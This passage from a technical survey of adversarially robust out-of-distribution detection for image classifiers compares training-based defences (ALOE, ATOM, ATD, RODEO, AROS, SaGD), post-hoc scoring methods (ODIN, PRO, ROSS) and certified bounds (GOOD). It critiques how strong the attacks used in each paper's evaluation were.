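$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big[-\log F_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{out}}}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log F_\theta(x+\delta)_k\Big]$$

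The first term covers in-distribution images x with correct class y. The search lowers the probability of y, and the update raises it again. The second term covers the example outliers and is smallest when all K classes have equal probability. With ten classes, its minimum is log 10 ≈ 2.30, while an output of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others gives 4.15. For this term, the search makes the network more confident about an outlier, and the update makes it less confident. Chen and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.5 and took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of pictures from the web.

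The search in the first term doesn't quite match an attack on the detector. A perturbation that makes the network assign a high probability to a wrong class gives a large loss but no false alarm, because the softmax score is still high. An attacker who wants a false alarm would instead push the output towards equal class probabilities.

The table compares ALOE with simpler versions of the same training. All use the softmax score on CIFAR-10, and the attacks change both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. The 1/255 results come from Chen and colleagues. The 8/255 results come from Azizmalayeri and colleagues, who trained the models for the larger budget.

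| Training data | Clean, 1/255 model | Attacked at 1/255 | Clean, 8/255 model | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, clean outliers | 0.985 | 0.251 | – | – |
| Attacked images, no outliers | 0.872 | 0.667 | 0.735 | 0.174 |
| Attacked images, clean outliers | 0.978 | 0.784 | 0.780 | 0.285 |
| Attacked images, attacked outliers (ALOE) | 0.983 | 0.913 | 0.843 | 0.287 |

Perturbing the outliers raised the attacked AUROC by 0.129 at the small budget but by only 0.002 at the large one. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that example outliers help only if they closely resemble the outliers the detector will later receive, which they usually don't. Much of the later work therefore tries to find or make better examples.

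### Choosing and generating outliers

A detector learns little from outliers that it already rejects easily. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) selects harder ones. Before each round of training, it scores 400,000 random outliers with the current model and sorts them, starting with those that look most in-distribution. It skips the first part of the list and trains on the next 100,000. On separate validation images, skipping 50,000 worked best for CIFAR-10 and skipping 200,000 worked best for CIFAR-100. The network has an extra output class for outliers, and the detection score is the negative of that class's probability.

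ATOM's robustness depended on both selecting its training outliers and perturbing them. When test outliers were attacked and in-distribution images were left clean, ATOM missed 20.6% of outliers on CIFAR-10. It missed about 44% when it trained on randomly chosen outliers, and nearly all of them when it trained without perturbations. ATOM also coped with changes it had not trained on. When the attacker could choose the most damaging of 75 corrupted versions of each outlier, the AUROC was 0.953 on CIFAR-10, though only 0.720 on CIFAR-100.

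ATD, from Azizmalayeri and colleagues, generates some of its outliers. It starts with an adversarially trained classifier and removes the last layer, which leaves a network f that turns an image into a feature vector. A second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that a feature vector comes from an in-distribution image. A third, the generator G, turns random numbers z into artificial feature vectors and tries to make D accept them. The objective is

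$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}\log\min_\delta D(f(x+\delta))+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{out}}}\log\!\big(1-\max_\delta D(f(x+\delta))\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_z\log\!\big(1-D(G(z))\big)$$

Both inner searches now act on the detection score itself. They lower D for in-distribution images and raise it for real example outliers, which are photographs of food. ATD doesn't perturb the generated vectors, because the generator already makes them to fool D and perturbing them as well gave worse results.

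ATD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 0.943 on clean data and 0.693 when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs are attacked at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding values are 0.877 and 0.553. Most of the robustness comes from the feature network. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced it with one trained in the ordinary way, the AUROC under attack fell to 0.029. With robust features and an ordinarily trained discriminator, it was still 0.511.

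*RODEO* generates whole images and gives a mathematical argument for what they should look like. Suppose a detector uses a single feature that is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for in-distribution inputs and mean 4 for the outliers that will appear in use. An attacker can move the feature by 0.5. The best threshold is halfway between the mean of the in-distribution inputs and the mean of the outliers used in training.

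| Centre of training outliers | Threshold | False alarms under attack | Missed outliers under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.6% | 30.9% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.02% | 69.1% |

If the training outliers are too far from the in-distribution data, they leave a wide gap, and the detector accepts real outliers that fall into it. The training outliers also need to be varied, because if they all lie on the positive side, the detector will accept an outlier at −4 as readily as a normal input. When real outliers may lie in any direction, the training outliers have to surround the in-distribution data.

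RODEO uses text to generate such outliers. For the class "screw", it finds related words such as "nail" and adds phrases such as "broken screw". A pretrained image generator then alters pictures of screws until CLIP, the image-text model that Fort attacked, rates them as a good match for the new label. Another CLIP check removes images that still look in-distribution. Finally, RODEO trains a classifier on attacked versions of the real and generated images.

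The RODEO paper also tested its argument on the earlier defences ALOE and ATD. It trained them with varied small photographs as outliers, then with house numbers, handwritten digits or noise instead. Both became worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 after the change, especially under attack.

### AROS and stable features

*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) presents AROS, a method that uses no outlier images. AROS also takes feature vectors from an adversarially trained classifier. It fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and samples artificial outliers from the low-probability regions.

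The features then pass through a differential equation, dz/dt = h(z), where h is a trained network. The solution starts at the image's feature vector z(0) and runs until t = 5, and a final layer classifies the result as in-distribution or outlier. This step is meant to shrink small displacements. A point z\* with h(z\*) = 0 is an equilibrium, and nearby points return to it if all eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives of h at z\* have negative real parts. In the simple case dz/dt = −(z − z\*), a displacement of 1 shrinks to e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007 by t = 5.

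AROS encourages every diagonal entry of the matrix to be negative and larger in size than the other entries in its row combined. This condition implies stability and is easier to check than stability itself. The training loss includes penalties for breaking it, one of which the paper gives as exp(−Σaᵢᵢ), where aᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries. Minimising that term would make the entries positive, the opposite of what the text describes. This is probably a misprint, but anyone who reimplements the method should check the sign.

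The stability theorems don't give AROS a certificate. They prove that some neighbourhood of an equilibrium is stable, but not how large it is, and the penalties encourage the theorems' condition without guaranteeing that it holds. An attack on the pixels may also move the equation's initial state, z(0), a long way.

The evidence for AROS is therefore experimental. Mirzaei and Mathis attacked the detection score on both in-distribution and outlier inputs, using PGD with 1,000 steps and 10 restarts. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, perturbations of up to 8/255 reduced the AUROC from 0.882 to 0.801. It was 0.764 under the strongest attack they tried, a version of AutoAttack that adapts to the model. Over 15 pairs of datasets, AROS averaged 0.740 under PGD, compared with 0.444 for RODEO. RODEO did better on one pair, CIFAR-10 against the scene photographs of LSUN,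 where it scored 0.851 and AROS scored 0.824.

Removing parts of AROS changed the result for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 as follows.

| Version | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.882 | 0.801 |
| Ordinary loss instead of the stability loss | 0.814 | 0.176 |
| Ordinarily trained feature network | 0.901 | 0.567 |
| Random noise as artificial outliers | 0.853 | 0.765 |

The 0.567 is surprisingly high. The layers that AROS adds receive only the feature vector, so if an attack gives an outlier the same features as an accepted image, they will also accept the outlier. Such an attack should be easy against an ordinarily trained network, and ATD fell to 0.029 when it used features from one. PGD may have missed perturbations that would have worked, for example because the differential equation makes the gradient less useful.

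Some of the other tests are evidence against this explanation. AutoAttack includes a random search that uses no gradients, and it lowered the full method's AUROC only to 0.789. Direct attacks also did more damage than perturbations made against other models, as they should. At 16/255, the AUROC was 0.703 under direct PGD and at least 0.823 under perturbations made against other models. A more decisive test would ignore the added layers and move an outlier's features directly towards those of an in-distribution image.

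### SaGD and the target of its attacks

Adversarial training can make the loss change abruptly as the weights change, which makes good weights hard to find. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called SaGD, which needs no example outliers. SaGD first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most. It computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights, which favours solutions where nearby weights also give a low loss. The network learns features in two curved spaces, one spherical and one hyperbolic. An image's score is the negative of its distance to the kth-nearest training image in feature space.

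Its reported AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 0.958 without an attack and 0.947 under PGD at 8/255, far above ATD's 0.693. But the attacks almost certainly targeted the classifier. Li and colleagues used five attacks from TorchAttacks, a standard toolbox for attacking classifiers, and don't describe changing them to target the nearest-neighbour score. Mirzaei and Mathis used the same toolbox but explain how they redirected the attacks to the detection score.

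The results also suggest that these attacks did not target the detection score. On CIFAR-100, SaGD's AUROC rose from 0.873 to 0.881 under PGD, which an attack on the score should not cause. ATD's results on CIFAR-100 were identical with and without FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. An undefended Mahalanobis detector kept an AUROC of 0.736 under PGD at 8/255, whereas Chen and colleagues reduced one to 0.325 at 1/255 by attacking its score. The 0.947 is therefore no reason to rank SaGD above ATD, and SaGD's robustness to a direct attack remains unknown.

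Even by the paper's own measure, the smoothing contributes little. Removing it lowered the average AUROC over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 data from 0.948 to 0.945 and raised the average FPR95 from 27.7% to 32.4%. Removing adversarial training lowered the AUROC to 0.804.

### One defence, several results

The table gives the clean and attacked AUROC that each paper reports on CIFAR-10. The first column shows each defence's result from the paper that introduced it, and the other columns show results from comparisons by other researchers.

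| Defence | Original paper | Azizmalayeri and colleagues | Mirzaei and Mathis | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 0.992 / 0.889 | 0.983 / 0.067 | 0.942 / 0.016 | 0.882 / 0.726 |
| ALOE | 0.983 / 0.913 | 0.843 / 0.287 | 0.788 / 0.161 | – |
| ATD | 0.943 / 0.693 | – | 0.820 / 0.371 | 0.942 / 0.796 |
| RODEO | – | – | 0.756 / 0.378 | – |
| AROS | 0.882 / 0.801 | – | – | – |
| SaGD | 0.958 / 0.947 | – | – | – |

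ATOM's results under attack range from 0.016 to 0.889. The 0.889 comes from a test that attacked only the outliers, and a result of 0.726 comes from attacks that probably targeted the classifier. ALOE's 0.913 is for a perturbation budget of 1/255.

ATD's fall from 0.693 to 0.371 has another cause, the choice of outliers. The 0.693 is an average from Azizmalayeri and colleagues that includes easy outliers such as handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 images. The 0.371 is for CIFAR-100 alone, whose images are much more similar to CIFAR-10's. On LSUN, Mirzaei and Mathis measured 0.681 for ATD, close to the original average.

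Only the comparison by Mirzaei and Mathis covers ATOM, ALOE, ATD, RODEO and AROS under a strong attack on the detection score. AROS clearly performs best in it, subject to the doubt about its gradients. RODEO used a transformer from CLIP, ATOM a DenseNet and the other three a WideResNet, so the training methods alone don't explain the differences in results. The comparison predates ROSS, the 2026 defence from Stoica and colleagues.

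### What the training costs

Robust training usually makes a detector worse on clean inputs. Over the 15 pairs of datasets in the AROS comparison, the best undefended detector had a clean AUROC of 0.934, against 0.820 for AROS, but its AUROC fell to 0.016 under attack. Pretraining can recover some of the loss on clean inputs. When Mirzaei and Mathis gave AROS a transformer already adversarially trained on ImageNet, its clean AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 rose from 0.882 to 0.943, but its AUROC under attack fell from 0.801 to 0.716. A developer who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer the pretrained version.

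Computing time is another cost. On a single graphics card, AROS took 30 hours to train for CIFAR-10 and 430 hours for ImageNet.

Example outliers also take work to prepare, because any that show in-distribution content teach the detector to reject normal inputs. Chen and colleagues had to remove the CIFAR images from their web collection before using it for ALOE. AROS avoids this work by training without real outliers. Adding food photographs as outliers raised its AUROC under attack only from 0.801 to 0.816.

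The hardest problem to avoid is that protecting in-distribution inputs conflicts with protecting outliers. An attacker who can perturb both can push their scores toward each other, so no threshold protects both once the attacker can move each score by more than half the gap between them. Training then has to produce features that separate the inputs more widely or that an attacker can't move as far.

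Azizmalayeri and colleagues saw the conflict in a two-dimensional example, where perturbing the in-distribution points during training enlarged the region that the detector accepted and perturbing the outliers shrank it. ATOM perturbs only outliers during training. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.447 when they attacked outliers and 0.156 when they attacked in-distribution images. ATD perturbs both, and its AUROCs were 0.862 and 0.837, respectively.

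### Is detection easier than classification?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, if computing time is ignored, letting a classifier reject inputs instead of labelling them at most doubles the perturbation budget it can withstand. A classifier with this option is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it.

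Tramèr turns any classifier of this kind into one that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly perturbed image x̂, the new classifier uses the original's label unless the original rejects x̂. In that case, it searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an image that the original accepts, and uses that image's label. If an attacker moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂, the search will succeed, because x itself is in range and the original accepts it. Any image it finds lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so its label must be correct. A similar construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into one with a reject option that is robust at ε.

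The search is far too slow for practical use with a deep network, but needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that data, rather than computing time, seems to limit robustness, so the theorem is a useful check on published claims. For example, a detection defence with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. Of 14 published detection defences, 12 implied classifiers far better than any then known.

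The theorem doesn't directly cover OOD detection. Its inputs all come from the training distribution, with no outliers, and rejecting a perturbed normal image counts as a success, whereas for an OOD detector it would be a false alarm. A detector that must accept perturbed in-distribution inputs and flag perturbed outliers is already a two-class classifier at the full perturbation budget, and it can't avoid errors by rejecting inputs.

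The theorem does apply when the detector's task is to catch attacked in-distribution images, as in the tests by Lorenz and colleagues. In those tests, the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 0.9995 at 4/255. If that result held for every attack, it would imply that an ImageNet classifier exists that is nearly as accurate at 2/255 as on clean images. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.49 under DeepFool, which suggests that the result does not hold for every attack.

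Tramèr's argument can also be adapted to outliers. Suppose a detector accepts clean in-distribution inputs and flags outliers even after any change of up to ε. A second detector can then be defined that accepts an input if the first accepts anything within ε/2 of it. This second detector still accepts an in-distribution input moved by up to ε/2, because the original is in range. It also still flags an outlier moved by up to ε/2, because everything in range is within ε of the original outlier, and the first detector flags all of it. The second detector therefore withstands both attacks at ε/2. A claim of robustness at 8/255 against attacks on outliers alone thus implies that a detector robust to both attacks at 4/255 exists, however slow, and deserves as much scrutiny as a direct claim of that robustness.

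## Hardening a trained detector without retraining

An alternative that takes less compute than adversarial training is to keep the trained network and change only how the detector computes its score. ODIN, PRO and ROSS do this by using how the score responds to small changes in the input. PRO and ROSS assume that a small change moves an outlier's score more than an in-distribution input's, while ODIN, the oldest of the three, assumes nearly the opposite. PRO and ROSS base their assumption on the idea that training smooths the network's output around the training data but not elsewhere.

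### ODIN and PRO

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, the detector that Sehwag and colleagues later attacked. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature T, often 1,000. The class probabilities are then all nearly equal, and the largest depends mainly on how far the top logit exceeds the average of the others. Next, ODIN takes one small step that raises this score and scores the result instead of the original image:

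$$\tilde{x}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\log S(x;T)\big)$$

The logarithm of the score rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, as in the linear example. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for outliers, even when both start with the same score, so the step helps separate the two groups. For one network, with Tiny ImageNet photographs as outliers, ODIN reduced the share of missed outliers from 34.7% to 4.3%.

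PRO, from Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, moves the input in the other direction. It replaces a score S with the lowest score near the input:

$$S^{*}(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}S(x+\delta)$$

PRO approximates this minimum by taking at most seven gradient descent steps and keeping the lowest score found. The search is short. One CIFAR-10 setting uses five steps of 0.001 on normalised pixel values, whereas an attack at 8/255 can change each pixel by 0.031.

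PRO works well on clean CIFAR-10 data. It reduced the average share of missed outliers from 41.0% to 29.6% when applied to GEN, a score that measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. In the same tests, ODIN missed 63.8% and plain softmax missed 37.2%. Chen, Yeh and colleagues attribute ODIN's result to its upward step, which makes the network more confident about outliers that resemble the training data but has little effect on in-distribution inputs because the network is already confident about them.

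The softmax score flattens near full confidence, which may partly explain the disagreement about which inputs are more sensitive. The same small change in the logits moves the score about 160 times as much at a confidence of 0.8 as at 0.999, and outliers usually get lower confidence. ODIN's high temperature removes this flattening. The flattening can't be the whole explanation, though, because PRO also worked at a temperature of 1,000.

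The advantage shrinks on larger problems. Chen, Yeh and colleagues found that the same perturbation shifts in-distribution scores more as the number of classes grows. On ImageNet, PRO slightly increased the share of easy outliers that softmax missed, from 51.5% to 52.9%. They tested PRO only on clean inputs, so the evidence about attacks comes from the ROSS paper.

### Median and spread

ROSS, from Stoica and colleagues, uses random noise instead of gradients. It makes 25 copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each, and scores every copy with an existing detector. It then computes the median score, S_med, and the spread σ_med, which is the median distance of the 25 scores from S_med. The final score is

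$$S_{\text{ROSS}}=\min(S_{95},S_{\text{med}})+\max(0,\,S_{\text{med}}-S_{95})\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right)$$

S₉₅ is the median score that 95% of held-out in-distribution inputs reach or exceed, and λ is 0.05. The table shows the calculation for two invented inputs, with S₉₅ = 8 and, for brevity, five copies of each.

| | Steady input | Unsteady input |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the copies | 8.90, 8.95, 9.00, 9.05, 9.20 | 7.8, 8.5, 9.0, 9.4, 10.1 |
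| Median | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Spread | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Multiplier, 1 + 0.05/spread | 2 | 1.1 |
| ROSS score | 8 + 1 × 2 = 10 | 8 + 1 × 1.1 = 9.1 |

An input with a median of 7 would keep a score of 7 whatever its spread. Stoica and colleagues restrict the bonus in this way because some outliers far from the training data have low scores that hardly vary, and a bonus for low spread would help them pass the detector.

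Because of this restriction, the bonus can never move an input across S₉₅. A detector with its threshold at S₉₅ therefore makes the same decisions with the bonus as with the median alone, which the paper doesn't discuss. The spread affects only AUROC and decisions at higher thresholds. On clean CIFAR-10 data with the GEN score, the paper reports an FPR95 of 53.8% for the median and 45.8% for ROSS. The formula allows this difference only if the threshold in the test was above S₉₅, presumably because the evaluation recomputed it from the test images. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the two figures differ by less than 0.4 percentage points.

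The spread is also an unreliable signal on its own. With the GEN score, its AUROC was 0.705 on CIFAR-10 but 0.344 on CIFAR-100 and 0.384 on ImageNet. On the two larger problems, outliers' scores usually varied less than those of in-distribution inputs, the opposite of the assumption behind ROSS. ROSS did about as well there as the median alone, which accounts for most of its performance.

### ROSS under attack

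Taking the median score over noisy copies of an input can help because an attack may push the input onto a narrow peak of the score, and noise moves most of the copies off that peak. It would not help with a purely linear score, because the median over many noisy copies equals the original score. The table shows CIFAR-10 results under an attack at 8/255 that raises the scores of outliers. fDBD is the distance-to-boundary score.

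| Score | AUROC, alone | AUROC, with ROSS | Missed outliers, alone | Missed outliers, with ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.038 | 0.527 | 99.99% | 89.8% |
| Energy | 0.032 | 0.512 | 99.99% | 93.7% |
| GEN | 0.035 | 0.543 | 99.99% | 88.1% |
| fDBD | 0.179 | 0.588 | 99.6% | 82.0% |

AUROC improves a lot, but even the best combination is only slightly better than chance and accepts 82% of the attacked outliers at the usual threshold. At 2/255 it accepts 51%. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, fDBD with ROSS has an AUROC of 0.447, which is worse than chance.

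Adversarial training appears to protect much better. In tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, which used different outliers, ATD kept an AUROC of 0.862 against the same kind of attack. Stoica and colleagues present ROSS as a lightweight first line of defence and accept that stronger attacks may require adversarially trained detectors. ROSS increased the time to score an image only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds, because a graphics card can process the 25 copies together.

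### Why ODIN and PRO protect one side

ODIN raises scores and PRO lowers them, so each works better against one attack than the other. If an attacker has lowered the scores of in-distribution inputs, those inputs probably already lie near a low point, and PRO's downward steps change them little. The same steps lower the untouched outliers, which restores some of the gap. If the attacker has raised the outliers instead, PRO's few small steps can't undo a much larger change. ODIN should show the reverse pattern, because outliers that an attacker has already raised gain little from another upward step. The CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation.

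| Score, CIFAR-100 | Lowered, 4/255 | Raised, 4/255 | Lowered, 8/255 | Raised, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.324 | 0.218 | 0.185 | 0.057 |
| ODIN | 0.278 | 0.314 | 0.048 | 0.109 |
| fDBD | 0.329 | 0.304 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| fDBD with PRO | 0.388 | 0.284 | 0.152 | 0.093 |

ODIN does better than softmax when the attacker raises the scores of outliers, and worse when the attacker lowers the scores of in-distribution inputs. The values here come from the results table in the ROSS paper. The paper's text swaps ODIN's two figures at 4/255, so the opposite conclusion appears there. PRO helps fDBD against the attack that lowers scores and slightly harms it against the attack that raises them.

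On CIFAR-10, the pattern is clear only for PRO. At 8/255, PRO increased fDBD's AUROC from 0.355 to 0.541 against the lowering attack, but only from 0.179 to 0.196 against the raising attack. ODIN's results there were close to softmax's.

In principle, PRO could withstand the raising attack by searching more widely. If it found the true minimum score over the attacker's whole budget, no attacker could raise an outlier's PRO score above the original image's plain score, because the original image would lie within the search range. But the detector would also be running a full-strength attack on every normal input, and the scores of undefended networks collapse under such attacks.

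### The price of noise

The amount of noise in ROSS determines the trade-off between performance on clean inputs and performance under attack. These results are for GEN with ROSS on CIFAR-10, and both attacks use a budget of 8/255.

| Noise | AUROC, clean | AUROC, lowered | AUROC, raised | Missed outliers, clean | Missed outliers, raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.448 | 0.189 | 32.2% | 95.7% |
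| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.549 | 0.439 | 36.1% | 85.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.569 | 0.543 | 45.8% | 88.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.558 | 0.505 | 82.1% | 83.9% |

With little noise, the detector works well on clean images but fails under attack. With noise of 0.25, the attack hardly changes the result, but only because the detector already misses 82% of clean outliers. Noise of 0.1 gives a higher AUROC than 0.25 in all three conditions.

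Training the network on noisy images is an obvious remedy, but it may remove some of the protection. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers that randomly alter their inputs. In its simplest example, the classifier assigns a number to one of two classes, centred at −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can move the number by 1.

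| Classifier | Correct on clean inputs | Share of those still correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Noise added, classifier refitted | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| Refitted, with a majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% |

The noise never increased the share of inputs classified correctly both before and after the attack. That share is the product of the two columns, which is 50% in every row. Noise seems to make the classifier more robust only when the columns are read separately. Real networks are not linear, and ROSS does increase AUROC under attack in absolute terms, so the example doesn't show that ROSS is useless. But Gao and colleagues also found the trade-off in image classifiers, where training on noisy images made attacks considerably more successful.

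### Was the adaptive test strong enough?

The attacks on ROSS above targeted only the base score, such as fDBD, without the noise, the median or the spread. An attacker who knows about ROSS would target the whole calculation and average the gradient over several noisy copies at each step. This averaging is called *expectation over transformation* (EOT), and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used it to break randomised defences.

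Stoica and colleagues ran one such test on CIFAR-10, with five copies and a budget of 4/255. The attack was weaker than the ordinary one, leaving AUROC about 3 percentage points higher and FPR95 about 7 points lower. They argue that the base score gives a more precise gradient than an average over noisy copies, and that moving the base scores far enough also moves their median. They cite Gao and colleagues' claim that averaging helps only when the noise reaches about 0.5. They also report that black-box attacks could not reliably degrade ROSS at budgets up to 8/255.

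These reasons are not conclusive. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so an adaptive attack that does worse is probably badly tuned. Five copies may be too few to estimate the gradient, which has 3,072 components for a CIFAR image, even though they are enough to estimate a median score (ROSS performs almost the same with 5 copies as with 100). For another randomised defence, *DRIFT* (2025) reports that increasing the number of copies per step from 5 to 20 reduced accuracy under attack by about 19 percentage points at budgets of 4/255 to 8/255.

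The work by Gao and colleagues also supports the argument less than it appears to. Their ordinary attacks included the defence and used fresh noise at every step, so they averaged over the noise across steps. The main attacks on ROSS, by contrast, included no noise. Several of the attacks that succeeded without explicit averaging also needed thousands of steps, and for a fixed number of steps, explicit averaging usually helped against added Gaussian noise. Gao and colleagues state that their result does not invalidate EOT for stronger adaptive tests.

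Stoica and colleagues say that the adaptive attack explicitly targeted ROSS, but not whether its objective included the spread, σ_med. This makes no difference for a threshold at S₉₅, because the attacker only has to raise the median. It could matter a great deal for AUROC, because the formula divides by the spread. Reducing the steady input's spread from 0.05 to 0.001 would raise its ROSS score from 10 to 59. With softmax, a strong attack might reduce the spread even if its objective doesn't include it, by pushing an outlier into the flat region near full confidence.

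An earlier detector shows why this possibility is worth testing. It recognised attacked images by how the classifier's output responded to noise. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated it with an attack that also imitated a normal image's response to noise. According to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, that attack averaged over 40 noisy copies per step and always succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues overcame 13 defences in total, and the developers of almost all of them had already reported adaptive tests.

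A stronger test of ROSS would start from the perturbation that the ordinary attack finds, average over many more copies, run once against the median and once against the full formula, and keep the more damaging result for each image. Until someone runs such a test, the 82% of outliers that get past fDBD with ROSS is best read as a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve.

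## Certifying a detector on images

To certify that a detector will keep flagging an outlier z, a method computes a number S̄(z) that no altered version of z can exceed:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}S(z+\delta)\;\le\;\bar S(z)$$

If S̄(z) is below the threshold, the detector flags z and every version of it within the budget, whatever attack someone invents later.

An outlier that the detector already accepts can't have such a certificate, because S̄(z) is never lower than the outlier's own score. Certificates cover only the outliers that someone has tested. If a developer certifies 60% of a random sample of house numbers, about 60% of other house numbers from the same source should be certifiable too, but the result gives no estimate for X-rays. Most of the certificates below rule out only missed outliers, so an attacker may still be able to cause false alarms.

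### Interval bounds

The simplest way to compute S̄(z) is *interval bound propagation*, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1, and an attacker can change each of its two inputs by up to 0.1 from 0.5, both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The neuron's output is then at most 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, when the first input is highest and the second is lowest, and at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2, in the opposite case.

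For a whole layer with weights W and constants b, let W⁺ contain the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. If the layer's inputs lie between l and u, its outputs lie between

$$l'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{+}l+W^{-}u+b)\quad\text{and}\quad u'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{+}u+W^{-}l+b)$$

The next layer starts from l′ and u′, and the same step repeats for each layer up to the score. The whole calculation takes little more computation than running the network twice.

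The range is exact for one neuron but usually too wide after several layers, because the method treats the neurons' ranges as independent, even though the neurons depend on the same inputs. Suppose a second neuron has the same weights as the first, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method uses only the two neurons' ranges, both 0.2 to 0.8, so it computes a range of −0.6 to 0.6. In an ordinary deep network, these errors build up until the bound is useless. Researchers therefore include the bounds in the training loss, so that the network learns weights that keep them narrow.

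### GOOD

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, used this idea to train GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection). The detection score is the softmax confidence. Let U_kl be the upper bound on the difference between logits k and l over the whole budget. The confidence then can't exceed

$$\max_k\frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-U_{kl}}}$$

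With ten classes, if U_kl is 1 for every pair of different classes, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹) ≈ 0.23. If U_kl is 5 for every pair, the limit is about 0.94. GOOD avoids the subtraction problem in the last layer by bounding each logit difference directly instead of subtracting the ranges of two logits.

In one example, the paper shows a picture of a chimpanzee to networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has no chimpanzee class. A network trained on clean example outliers had low confidence in the picture, but became overconfident after an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 0.01. GOOD's confidence provably stays below 22.7% under any attack within that limit, and the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

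During training, GOOD minimises the usual classification loss on in-distribution images plus log(U²/2 + 1) for each example outlier, where U is the largest of the bounds U_kl. The logarithm is necessary because U can start out orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss. GOOD also increases the budget gradually.

The example outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from it, but other pictures of the ten classes remained, and training on these as outliers teaches a detector to reject normal inputs. They therefore applied the bounds only to a fixed share of the outliers in each batch, the easiest to bound, and used the unperturbed loss for the rest.

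To sum up the certificates for a whole test set, they computed a *guaranteed AUROC*, in which every outlier z has the score S̄(z) and every in-distribution image keeps its clean score. No attack on the outliers within the budget can push the AUROC below this value. An actual attack gives an upper limit on the worst-case AUROC, which therefore lies between the two values. The table shows GOOD's results with CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data, CIFAR-100 as outliers and a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255.

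| Share of training outliers with bounds | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.929 | 0.225 | 0.000 |
| 40% | 0.896 | 0.382 | 0.248 |
| 80% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| 100% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

Bounding a larger share of the outliers improves the guarantee and closes the gap between it and the detector's performance under attack, but it makes clean detection worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider bounding 80% of the outliers the best compromise.

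Guarantees are much stronger when the outliers look nothing like the training data. With SVHN house numbers as in-distribution data and a budget of 0.03, the guaranteed AUROC was at least 0.973 for all four sets of outliers. With handwritten digits and a budget of 0.3, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.994 for grey photographs but only 0.033 for handwritten letters. An attack lowered the AUROC for letters to 0.538, so the worst case is known only to lie between 0.033 and 0.538.

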